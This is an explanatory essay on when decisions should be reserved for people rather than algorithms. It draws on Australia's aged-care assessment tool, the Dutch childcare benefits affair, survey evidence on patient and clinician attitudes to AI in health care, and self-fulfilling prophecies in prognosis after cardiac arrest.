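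A real test would compare the algorithm's classes with independent expert judgements or with the care people turned out to need. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies have measured how well the assessments predict services and outcomes. It also argues that the error rates of the tool's 11 clinical tests compound when the algorithm combines them. This is less convincing, because errors in separate tests can also partly cancel out, and only such a comparison would show which happens here.

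### Assessors who could not change the class

HelloCare (2025) reported that official guidance in May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2025), published on the day the new programme began, included new guidance on using the result. The department's summary for staff limited overrides to short-term care, such as the end-of-life pathway, and to residential care. Assessors were not to use an override to move a person between classes of continuing home support, for example from class 3 to class 4.

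The override function stayed in the software, but assessors had no authority to change the class. An assessor who used the function had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and take up any breaches of the guidance with the organisations that employ the assessors.

Some politicians questioned whether the law required this. In *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026), the senator objected that the rule cited in the guidance does not mention overriding. The department reads the rule as prescribing the criteria for each class so exactly that no other class can be assigned. A rule can do that without using the word "override", and the Ombudsman later agreed that assessors have no authority under current law to replace the result. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override while preparing the 2024–25 budget.

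The briefing also included a question about whether the algorithm would consider hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The suggested answer listed the three layers and said that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding. Hardship is not one of the layers, so the algorithm would consider it only where it affected a person's answers about abilities, support or complicating conditions.

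A human assessment delegate still formally makes each decision. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. An official, Julia Atkinson, replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person. Checking the answers is worthwhile because a single wrong one could deprive someone of a good deal of care. But a delegate who is satisfied with the answers must approve the resulting class, even if they think it is absurd.

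Automation bias could still occur in this system, because an assessor who had come to trust the tool might stop looking for mistakes in the answers. But automation bias cannot explain the complaints that attracted attention, in which assessors saw that a result was unsuitable and could do nothing about it. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has nevertheless attributed wrong results to the assessors. That is fair if they entered a wrong answer, but otherwise it puts them in Elish's moral crumple zone.

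### The case for consistency

The department had a serious reason to limit discretion. Greg Pugh, one of its senior officials, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20–25% of home-care packages at the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. People had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

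The gap between 25% and 60% is hard to explain by differences in health alone, and people who received too little because they were assigned a strict assessor had good reason to complain. But the figures do not show which assessors were right. The unspent money is also hard to interpret, because people may leave a budget unspent when they cannot find a care worker.

Since funds are limited, generosity to one person can mean less for another. Suppose a programme has A$20 million, enough for 1,000 people at A$20,000 each. If assessors raise the budgets of 100 people by A$10,000 each, that uses A$1 million, and 50 others have to go without or wait. Assessors never meet the people who wait, so these people are easy to overlook. If assessors could correct only underestimates, they would tend to push other people back, as triage software does when it can only move patients up.

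This is a reason to limit overrides, but it does not require a ban. The programme could set aside 2% of its budget, or A$400,000, which would pay for 40 such increases. The department could publish how often each organisation uses them, so a region that behaved like those with the 60% rate would soon stand out.

The algorithm also delivers less consistency than the department's argument suggests. It gives the same class to people with the same answers, but assessors still have to decide on the answers. Under the manual, they should have people demonstrate everyday tasks where possible, because this reveals more than asking. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone, so the assessor cannot watch the person get out of a chair. Two equally frail people could receive different classes because one was too proud to admit over the telephone that she struggles.

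### Reviews and a way around the ban

A person who disagrees with their class has 28 days to ask the department for a review. According to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by Coalition politician David Batt, officials confirmed 989 requests in the first five months (almost 200 a month), compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 (about 14 a month).

The share of decisions changed depends heavily on which reviews one counts. At the time of the Senate hearing, the department had finished 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13%. Aged Care Guide later gave a fuller count, in which reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed the decision in 24% of all requests, but in 59% of those they ruled on. Neither figure measures the algorithm's error rate, for the same reason that appeals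 against insurers do not measure how often refusals are wrong.

Reviewers presumably have to apply the same rules as assessors. If so, they can correct a mistaken answer but cannot help someone whose accurate answers lead to an unsuitable class. A later reassessment would have the same limit and might involve a wait. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reported that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

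The department has since let assessors reopen an assessment and amend the answers. Sector experts call this a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Assessors can now correct honest mistakes, but one who thinks a man needs class 5 can also make him look frailer on paper until the tool assigns that class. An assessor who refuses to do this leaves the client with less care.

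Discretion would then return in a worse form than an open override, because nobody would record the real reason for the change or be able to check whether it was a good one. The false answers might also end up in the data the department uses to adjust the algorithm.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the response

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026 and published the results on 26 October. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change automated results, even those they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had not complied with either of the two Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions.

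The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. The Ombudsman also noted that the department's trials predated both the current law and the current version of the tool.

The Ombudsman did not check whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Collected complaints like these don't show how common errors are, because they come from people who were unhappy, and the department has carried out hundreds of thousands of assessments.

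It therefore remains possible that the algorithm is more accurate on average than the assessors it overrules. If so, an unrestricted power to override it might make the average result worse, just as a doctor can lower the accuracy of good diagnostic software by overturning its right answers. The Ombudsman recommends a narrower power, with legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. How much good this would do depends on how well delegates recognise such cases. The department could find out by having clinicians assess a random sample of people in full, notes included, without seeing the class the algorithm assigned.

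The Greens, the Coalition and Pocock sponsored a bill to let assessors overturn a result that underestimates a person's needs or priority, and the Senate passed it on 2 July 2026, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor party voted against it. On the same day, the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would design its own form of human oversight, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). In August, the Senate voted against automated aged-care assessments altogether, according to The Greens' *Labor humiliation*.

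The Senate cannot make law without the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and assessors still could not override the system in late October. The department only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets classes and priorities, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

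The new route could become a hardship assessment or change very little, depending on how the government defines "exceptional". If a reviewer may consider anything that makes a result plainly unsuitable, the woman whose husband is about to start chemotherapy might qualify. If the government issues a closed list of circumstances, that list will be another rule, and people whose troubles are not on it will be no better off. Because the route opens after the decision, it will help only people who know about it and are well enough to apply.

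### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials took part throughout, and the worst harm came from the rule they applied. Parents received an advance from the tax authority towards the cost of childcare and paid the rest themselves. For years, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share.

For example, a mother with childcare costs of €10,000 a year might receive 90% from the state and have to pay the remaining €1,000 herself. If she could prove only €800 of that, the all-or-nothing rule would require her to repay the full €9,000. A proportional rule would recognise €9,800 of costs and a benefit of €8,820, so she would repay €180.

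The parliamentary committee that investigated the Dutch childcare benefits scandal published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The legislation had no hardship clause that would have let officials spare a family, and the committee held Parliament partly responsible for that omission. It also criticised the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of the law for years. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned in January 2021.

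The authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to check. Officials may have been more suspicious of families the model flagged, which would be automation bias. But under the rule, even an official who was convinced that a mother was honest would have reclaimed the €9,000. Applying the rule consistently did not help her either, because it harmed everyone in her position equally.

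The officials may have had more power than they thought. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, reversed its earlier position and ruled that the law allowed the authority to reclaim only part of a benefit. Parliament added an explicit hardship provision the following year. Until then, officials had worked on the understanding that they had to reclaim the full amount, which affected families just as a real legal requirement would have.

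The proportional rule would have protected the mother in the example without any discretion, and a computer could have applied it. But a father who lost all his receipts in a house fire could prove none of his costs, so he would have to repay everything under the proportional rule too. To spare him, somebody would have to hear about the fire, decide whether to believe him and have the authority to let him keep the money.

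## Arguments for and against reserving decisions for people

Most people would agree that the father who lost his receipts in a fire deserved to have a person hear his case, but it is harder to say which other decisions should be reserved for people. Reserving a decision for a person takes time and can reduce accuracy, so general unease about computers is a poor reason to do it. Five specific arguments recur in the debate, and each is convincing for some decisions and weak for others.

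### The decision turns on values

1. Some decisions depend on how much the possible outcomes matter, as well as on how likely they are.
2. Software can predict outcomes, but it cannot settle how much they should matter.
3. A person should therefore make these decisions.

Suppose an operation would cut a violinist's risk of tumour recurrence from 10% to 4%, but has a 5% chance of leaving her left hand numb. Software may estimate all three figures better than her surgeon can, but whether the operation is worth it depends on how much playing matters to her.

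In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against any general right to have a person decide, but still considers machines unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) similarly thinks governments may use algorithms for pure prediction, but not where an official must balance a prediction against other considerations.

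One objection is that people can settle the values in advance and write them into the software. A hospital might decide that missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as rushing a patient who could have waited. The software should then rank as urgent anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 in 21 (about 4.8%). This may be better than leaving the choice to each nurse, because the public can see the figure and dispute it.

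Fixed weights work when the same weights should apply to everyone. They fail for the violinist, because the weights are hers to choose. The argument supports reserving the decision for her, and a surgeon who ignored her wishes would be no better than software that did. Fixed weights also fail when an official must by law balance several aims that nobody has ranked. Huq therefore rejects a proposal to automate legal judgments, because the proposal assumes that the law has a single goal, such as efficiency.

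What looks like a prediction can also hide a value judgment. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes software that gives a bone-marrow cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell but reports only "plasma cell". Enough plasma cells can lead to a diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, and to chemotherapy. Whoever chose to report borderline cells this way made a tradeoff between missed cancers and needless treatment, perhaps without noticing.

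### Relevant facts lie outside the data

1. A fair decision takes account of everything relevant about the person.
2. Software considers only the kinds of fact its designers provided for, and some relevant facts are too unusual to foresee.
3. Somebody who can consider those other facts should therefore decide.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the ideal behind this argument individual justice. It means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can serve this ideal, and distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination. A system that treats everyone with the same recorded facts identically could still fail to do individual justice.

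But people generalise too. An official who believes the father's story relies on past experience of fires and of people who lied about them. Huq points out that designers can give a machine evidence about the individual, and that if a missing fact matters, adding it to the data will help everyone in the same position. LLMs, which came into wide use after Huq and Binns wrote, make this objection stronger because they can read a letter about a fire even if the form had no box for one.

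Adding facts to the data helps with circumstances that recur, but no list will cover every circumstance. An LLM could process a description of an unforeseen one and request evidence, but somebody still has to make the value judgment about whether it justifies an exception. The argument from missing facts therefore shows that people need a way to bring new facts into the decision, but it supports having a human make the decision only when the importance of those facts is open to judgment.

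Binns also warns that applying human judgment unevenly can itself create inequities, since some people will get individual justice and others will not. Some unevenness may still be reasonable. *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* (van Toorn, 2025) discusses plans to calculate disability budgets automatically in Australia. Automation might work well enough for people whose disabilities fit standard categories, but it is most likely to misjudge those whose disabilities are complex or fluctuating. They have the most to gain from a human decision, provided that somebody can identify their cases.

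### Someone must answer for the decision

1. People harmed by a decision should be able to get an explanation and a correction from somebody who is responsible for it.
2. Software cannot take responsibility.
3. A person should therefore make the decision.

This conclusion goes further than the premises. A hospital's medical director can be responsible for a system without making any of its decisions, just as she is for the laboratory's machines. Green argues that putting a junior person in charge of each decision often lets more powerful people escape blame. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial-recognition software. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the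 time.

A director who is responsible for thousands of decisions may know nothing about any one of them. A patient needs to reach somebody who can open the file, explain what happened and correct any mistake. This is a good reason to name such a person, but they should be held responsible for the original decision only if they controlled it. Gitau notes that nobody has settled how to divide responsibility among the clinician who accepts a bad recommendation, the developer who built the system and the institution that installed it.

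### The harm cannot be undone

1. An appeal can fully correct an error only if its effects are reversible.
2. Some decisions, such as to amputate a leg, have effects that nobody can reverse.
3. A person should therefore check these decisions before they take effect.

Green points out that even when an appeal could help, it puts the burden on people already harmed. Many lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and the remedy may be slow. For example, a tenant who loses her flat because her benefit stopped does not get it back when the payments resume.

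One objection to reserving decisions for people when mistakes could cause permanent harm is that accuracy matters more in these cases, and a human reviewer can add more errors than she corrects. For example, if she corrects 60 of the software's errors but wrongly overturns 98 of its right decisions, her review results in 38 more errors overall.

But the reviewer may be able to order another test, or continue a benefit for a month while she learns more, instead of making a final decision. If she is only allowed to postpone decisions, her 98 mistakes cause delays, while her 60 good interventions still give someone a chance to prevent permanent harm. The argument is most convincing when waiting is safe, which it often isn't in an emergency department. It is also clearly strong for decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

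### The person is owed a hearing

1. People facing an important decision have a claim to put their case to whoever makes it, even if this does not change the result.
2. Only another person can listen in the way this requires.
3. A person should therefore make the decision.

This argument would apply even if software never made a mistake. Tom Tyler's research also suggests a practical benefit, since people who feel that an official has heard them appear more willing to obey the law afterwards. Huq notes, however, that others have challenged the evidence.

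Huq doubts that human decisions always show people more respect than automated ones. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to explain her troubles to a powerful stranger who has only a few minutes and may dislike her. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Huq also does not think that the hope of mercy can support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

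If some people prefer software, an agency could offer a choice, so that those who want a hearing can still have one. On this argument, people are owed a hearing from somebody with the discretion to change the result. An Australian aged-care assessor may listen for three hours and still have no power to change the person's funding class.

### Inconsistency, cost and better software

An argument against reserving decisions for people is that human decisions may be less fair than automated ones, because different officials often treat similar cases differently. Huq cites federal sentencing in the US. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, differences between judges grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Green reports that judges using risk scores often treated Black defendants more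 harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) call the claim that machines decide better because people decide badly the "Awful Human Argument", and are sceptical of it for decisions about people. They argue that algorithms change the nature of a decision. A formula may be more consistent than an official because it measures something narrower, such as how many tasks a woman can do unaided rather than what help she needs. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was also consistent. Inconsistency is therefore a stronger objection to human discretion when people agree on what a right answer looks like. Still, an agency can usually correct a biased formula more easily than the habits of several hundred officials.

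Another objection is that review takes staff time away from other work, so it has to do more good than that work would. An agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year and spends 20 minutes reviewing each would need about 66,700 hours, or 39 full-time staff working 1,700 hours each. If it instead spent an hour on each of the 4,000 most doubtful cases, it would need fewer than three staff. The objection is therefore strong against reviewing every decision, but much weaker against reserving a small group of them.

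Huq suggests that people might be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that avoids flawed training data and meets common standards of performance. The system would also have to respect privacy, equality and fair procedure, though Huq leaves the details for later work. This use of "calibrated" is broader than the statistical one, which means that a system's stated probabilities match what happens. For example, of every 100 people given a 70% chance of an outcome, about 70 have it.

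The argument for this right is that legal protections should reduce wrong decisions across the whole population, and improving a system can help more people than reviewing complaints. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants. If 100 of them complain and reviewers correct 60 of those decisions, 440 people remain wrongly refused. Improving the system to cut these errors by 40% would leave 300 wrongly refused, and would help people who would never have complained.

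The weak point is what happens to the other 300. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an American woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq replies that an error does not by itself prove a wrong, since even criminal trials accept some risk of convicting the innocent, and that what matters is whether the system was flawed. This does little to help someone who needs a home this month, and an individual would struggle to prove that a whole system was badly calibrated. An agency could both review complaints and repair the system, using the complaints to help find its faults.

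### False reassurance

Another objection to human oversight, made by Green, is that if people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to do so makes a bad system look safe, and the government may adopt a system it should have rejected. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms that Green examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. There was little evidence to support any of the three approaches.

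Governments can also use oversight to defend contradictory claims. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a second opinion. Wisconsin's highest court let judges use risk scores in sentencing, but upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a score serves no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

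The claim that people "cannot" perform oversight is too strong. Many of the experiments Green cites tested members of the public, and in one study, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's errors. Clinicians' results also vary by task, as the comparisons with software alone showed. But Green can accept this and still ask agencies to prove that their own reviewers catch errors before the agencies rely on those reviewers. Even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust scheme acceptable, because they would only apply it more accurately.

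Green argues that governments should automate only some decisions. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of it. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In other cases people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. A government agency would have to publish its reasons and evidence, and win public approval, before using an algorithm.

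### Hardship assessment and the power to refuse

Part of a hardship assessment is arithmetic. Suppose a woman must repay A$150 a fortnight on an old debt. She receives A$1,100 and spends A$1,010 on rent, food and medicine, so the repayment would leave her A$60 short. Software could calculate this and cut the repayment to A$90 without asking anybody. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher compare automating simple decisions like this to using a calculator. They consider it more dangerous to automate "evaluative" decisions, where someone has to weigh several factors and there is no single right answer.

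The woman might also spend A$80 a fortnight driving her sister to chemotherapy. Software can ask for the hospital's appointment letters, but it cannot decide whether the trips are essential when the sister could take a bus. That depends on how ill the sister is, what the two owe each other and how much weight the public should give to family care. According to the arguments from values and missing facts, a person should decide these questions. The woman also has a claim to be heard before somebody tells her the trips don't count.

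An agency could let software grant relief but allow only a person to refuse it. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 400 deserve relief. Officials working alone wrongly refuse 10% of the deserving and wrongly accept 5% of the other 600, which makes 40 wrong refusals and 30 wrong grants. If the software first approves 250 clear cases, ten of them mistakenly, and officials decide the other 750 with the same error rates, wrong refusals fall to 16 and wrong grants rise to about 40. At half an hour per case, the officials also save 125 hours.

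The gain depends on officials judging the remaining cases on their merits. If they take the software's failure to approve someone as a sign of a weak case, they may refuse more of the 160 deserving people who are left. If they wrongly refuse 25% of them, that makes 40 people, the same number as before, and the benefit is gone. Those cases are probably harder than the ones the software approved, so errors are likely to rise somewhat anyway. The agency could mix in some clear cases at random, so that officials cannot tell whether the software has already declined to approve a case.

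Huq considers a similar arrangement in which only people whom the machine turns down can get a human review, and raises three objections: undeserving people will appeal too, wealth or education may determine who appeals, and money given to the wrong person is unavailable to somebody in need. Automatic referral removes the need to appeal, although people still have to apply. Wrong grants still cost money, however. In the example, the agency makes about ten more of them to avoid 24 wrong refusals, and with a fixed budget it would have to take that money from something else.

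The second objection is that a person has nothing to add if the law lists the relevant facts in advance. This objection is sound for a simple age limit but not for hardship, which is an open standard. Huq also argues that reviewing cases one by one delays improvements to the software. An agency could avoid this by turning reasons that officials often accept, such as a house fire, into automatic grounds for relief.

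The rule is harder to apply when the decision is an amount. A class 3 home-care budget is more than class 2 but less than class 4, so it partly grants and partly refuses a request for class 4. The rule would have to treat any award below what the person asked for as a refusal. It would also need a time limit, because an application left in a queue for six months is in effect refused. Interim relief would reduce the harm from such a delay.

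### When the signer merely defers

Four of the five arguments for reserving decisions for people fail almost completely if the person who signs simply accepts the software's result. The signer has not weighed any values or considered any missing facts. A patient who explains her case to someone who would approve the result regardless has not had a real hearing. The signature also does not protect against irreversible harm, although waiting for it may give the patient time to object.

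The argument from responsibility holds only in part when a clinician signs off on the software's recommendation without checking it. There is a named person to blame, but she can explain the decision only by repeating the software's output. If she had no time to check, she is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over. If she had time and chose not to check, blaming her is fair, but the patient still did not get the clinical judgment that her signature implied.

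Some deference is sensible, however. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews in which 16 of 20 clinicians agreed that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any AI-advised decision for people with several long-term conditions. Yet one general practitioner would not double-check the tool's output, because doing so would "do away with the value of it". This objection is reasonable if good evidence shows that the software is reliable for a routine task. A doctor's signature would then add nothing, so the hospital should let the software make the decision and hold somebody responsible for the system.

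In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) want regulators to decide what role a human should play before requiring one to be involved. A person who signs off on decisions to add missing facts needs to meet the patient or read the file, while a person who has to explain the decision needs to understand how the software reached it.

### What patients and clinicians prefer

Patients in several studies accept AI as help for a doctor but reject it as a replacement. Of 162 people attending hospital for scans, 78% thought AI in health care would be useful and 71% wanted doctors to be responsible for decisions involving it, according to *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*. These patients strongly opposed decisions by AI alone. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of American-style patient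 and family councils rated whether AI should make treatment decisions autonomously, and their average rating was 1.38 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The group was small, nearly all white and mostly university-educated.

In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, members of Australian dialogue groups thought that decisions about a patient's health required more than data. Participants in *Community perspectives on health AI* wanted patients and human providers to decide, and one wanted the patient or a representative to always have the final say. In *Cautious optimism*, one participant wanted a human always involved in health care but would let software run independently when less was at stake. Another thought that some individual decisions needed no oversight.

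A larger survey suggests that the kind of software matters too. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults from an online panel in mid-2024. Each participant read descriptions of six medical decisions and rated statements such as "I trust the doctor and AI to make a recommendation". Participants trusted a doctor alone most, a doctor with a simple risk calculator less, and a doctor with AI least. But when asked which they preferred, more chose the doctor with the calculator than either alternative. They had read that calculators can easily explain their results and that AI sometimes cannot, which may have influenced their answers. Every option included a doctor, so the results do not show what people think of AI acting alone.

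Wanting to be told about AI use is different from wanting a person to make the decision. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 72% of American adults surveyed by Pew Research Center in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them if they were using AI in their care. Pew also asked 1,737 people whether a provider "should tell you" about particular uses, and 81% said yes for making a diagnosis, 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling an appointment. Someone could want to know about all three and still be happy for software to handle the refill.

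Physicians also distinguish between tasks. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* reports a national survey of about 2,700 physicians. Forced to choose, 65.8% valued their own autonomy above an AI model's clinical efficacy, but all but 1.7% could name a setting in which AI might begin to prescribe drugs. The most popular settings were treatment with standard guidelines (73.7%) and decisions on whether to extend a current therapy (55.2%). Doctors interviewed for *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* accepted AI for decisions that follow a protocol, but wanted room to depart from the protocol. In the small pretest reported in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, all participants wanted physicians to keep making the clinical decisions, but they disagreed about whether AI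 could do triage.

People's stated views on AI in health care may differ from their behavior. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 American adults by SSRS, 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. Becker's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* reports that about 51% of the adults in the same poll had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. Respondents may distrust a hospital's AI more than a chatbot they chose themselves, or they may have had no doctor to ask.

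Patients' preferences are good evidence about whether patients will accept a decision and feel heard. They also give hospitals a reason to offer a choice, but they cannot show that a doctor will make fewer mistakes or check the software's work. Patients who want a doctor to be responsible probably imagine one who thinks about their case, and a signature on an unread draft would not satisfy that wish. Physicians' answers about their autonomy also need some caution, because they are partly answering about their own status.

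### Four decisions compared

The table rates how well each argument supports having a person make the decision, assuming the person has the time, information and authority to do it properly. "Routine prescription" means renewing a drug for a stable patient under a standard guideline.

| Argument | Routine prescription | Coverage denial | Hardship assessment | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Weak, unless the patient has to weigh side effects | Weak for a fixed list of covered items; stronger for judging medical need | Strong, because someone must decide how much harm justifies an exception | Moderate; the hospital can set the cutoff in advance |
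| Missing facts | Moderate; the patient may have a new symptom | Strong if the file contains reasons that the billing code leaves out | Strong, because unusual circumstances are often the whole case | Strong; a nurse can see and question the patient |
| Responsibility | Weak; someone can be responsible for the system | Strong; the patient needs reasons and a correction | Strong; the claimant needs reasons and a correction | Moderate; the nurse is responsible only for what she could check |
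| Irreversible harm | Weak for most drugs; strong for dangerous ones | Strong if the patient has not yet had the treatment; weaker if only a bill is at stake | Strong if someone could lose a home or essential care | Mixed; a missed emergency can kill, but so can waiting for a check |
| Hearing | Weak if the patient can easily reach a clinician | Strong, especially where medical need is in dispute | Strong | Weak as a reason to delay urgent care, though patients must be able to report symptoms |

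## Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment

Nobody can correct a mistaken decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment after the patient has died, whereas a wrongly refused claimant can appeal and a nurse can move a patient who is in the wrong queue. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore stronger here than for any of the four decisions in the table. The patient's death also makes it unusually hard to find out whether the prediction behind the decision was right.

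### How doctors and families decide

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old man whose heart suddenly stops. Doctors restart it, but he remains in a coma on life support. After several days of tests, they expect that if he ever wakes, he will have a lasting disorder of consciousness and an extremely poor quality of life. The doctors and his family agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies.

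The decision starts with a prognosis, which in Hans's case rests on tests of his brain. The doctors then need to know what he would have wanted. They might learn this from an advance directive, a document in which people record their wishes about future treatment. But most people never write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. A surrogate, usually a close relative, therefore speaks for the patient. In many countries the surrogate must follow the standard of substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen.

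The clinical team also judges whether treatment can still achieve anything worthwhile. In the Netherlands, doctors may legally stop treatment that they consider futile.

Software could help with the prognosis, for example by estimating that Hans has a 5% chance of waking. Whether that chance justifies weeks on a ventilator and a life with severe disability depends on what Hans values, as with the violinist's operation.

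Researchers also make value judgments when they define the outcomes they predict. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) counts patients who leave hospital conscious but dependent on others as having a good outcome, because most of them keep improving. Many other studies count dependence as a poor outcome if it persists three or six months after the arrest. A 90% risk of a "poor outcome" may therefore include the chance of a life that Hans would have accepted.

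### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Withdrawal of treatment after a poor prognosis is the most common cause of death among patients hospitalized after a cardiac arrest, according to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*. If doctors stop treatment after a model predicts that a patient will not recover, and the patient dies, the prediction will look correct in the records even if it was wrong.

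Suppose a model predicts that 60 of 100 patients in a coma will not recover. Doctors withdraw treatment from those 60, six of whom would have recovered with continued treatment, and keep treating the other 40.

| | If all 100 had continued treatment | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients predicted not to recover | 54 do not recover, 6 recover | 60 die |
| 40 patients predicted to recover | 15 do not recover, 25 recover | 15 do not recover, 25 recover |
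| Overall accuracy | 79% | 85% |
| Predictions of no recovery that come true | 90% | 100% |
| Recoveries that the model failed to predict | 6 of 31 (19%) | 0 of 25 |

The 100% figure does not measure how accurate the model is. If doctors always stopped treatment after a prediction of no recovery, a model that picked patients at random would also score 100%. Retraining the model on these records would make it worse, because they would count all 60 patients as beyond help. Doctors who rely on their own judgment face the same problem, because when they stop treatment for a patient who would have recovered, they never see the recovery.

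Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves. In their example, a hospital uses a model to predict cancer patients' survival and gives radiotherapy only to those predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best.

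Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long with it and 20 without it. Before the hospital used the model, the model scored 0.65 on the ranking measure described for sepsis models. Once the hospital withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die within six months and the score rises to 0.75.

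Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted probabilities match outcomes both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has changed no outcomes and was useless for choosing treatment. Their proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody and the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Even outside this case, a hospital has to compare how patients fare with and without the model, because the model's accuracy doesn't show whether using it helps them.

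### How researchers try to avoid it

Many studies assume that every patient whose doctors withdrew treatment would have done badly, which is true only if the doctors were never wrong. Elmer and colleagues point out that leaving these patients out does not solve the problem, because the remaining patients are no longer typical.

Elmer and colleagues instead had experts review the cases of 1,431 patients at one American centre who had died after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 867 died after treatment was withdrawn for a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest died from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts studied each case and separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

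In 36.2% of cases, all the experts put the chance of recovery below 1%. In 15.9%, all of them put it at 1% or more, and in the other 47.9% they disagreed. At least one expert therefore put it at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases. That is a low threshold, because one expert's estimate of 1% was enough to meet it. At least one expert gave a chance of 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, and all of them did so in only 18 cases. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

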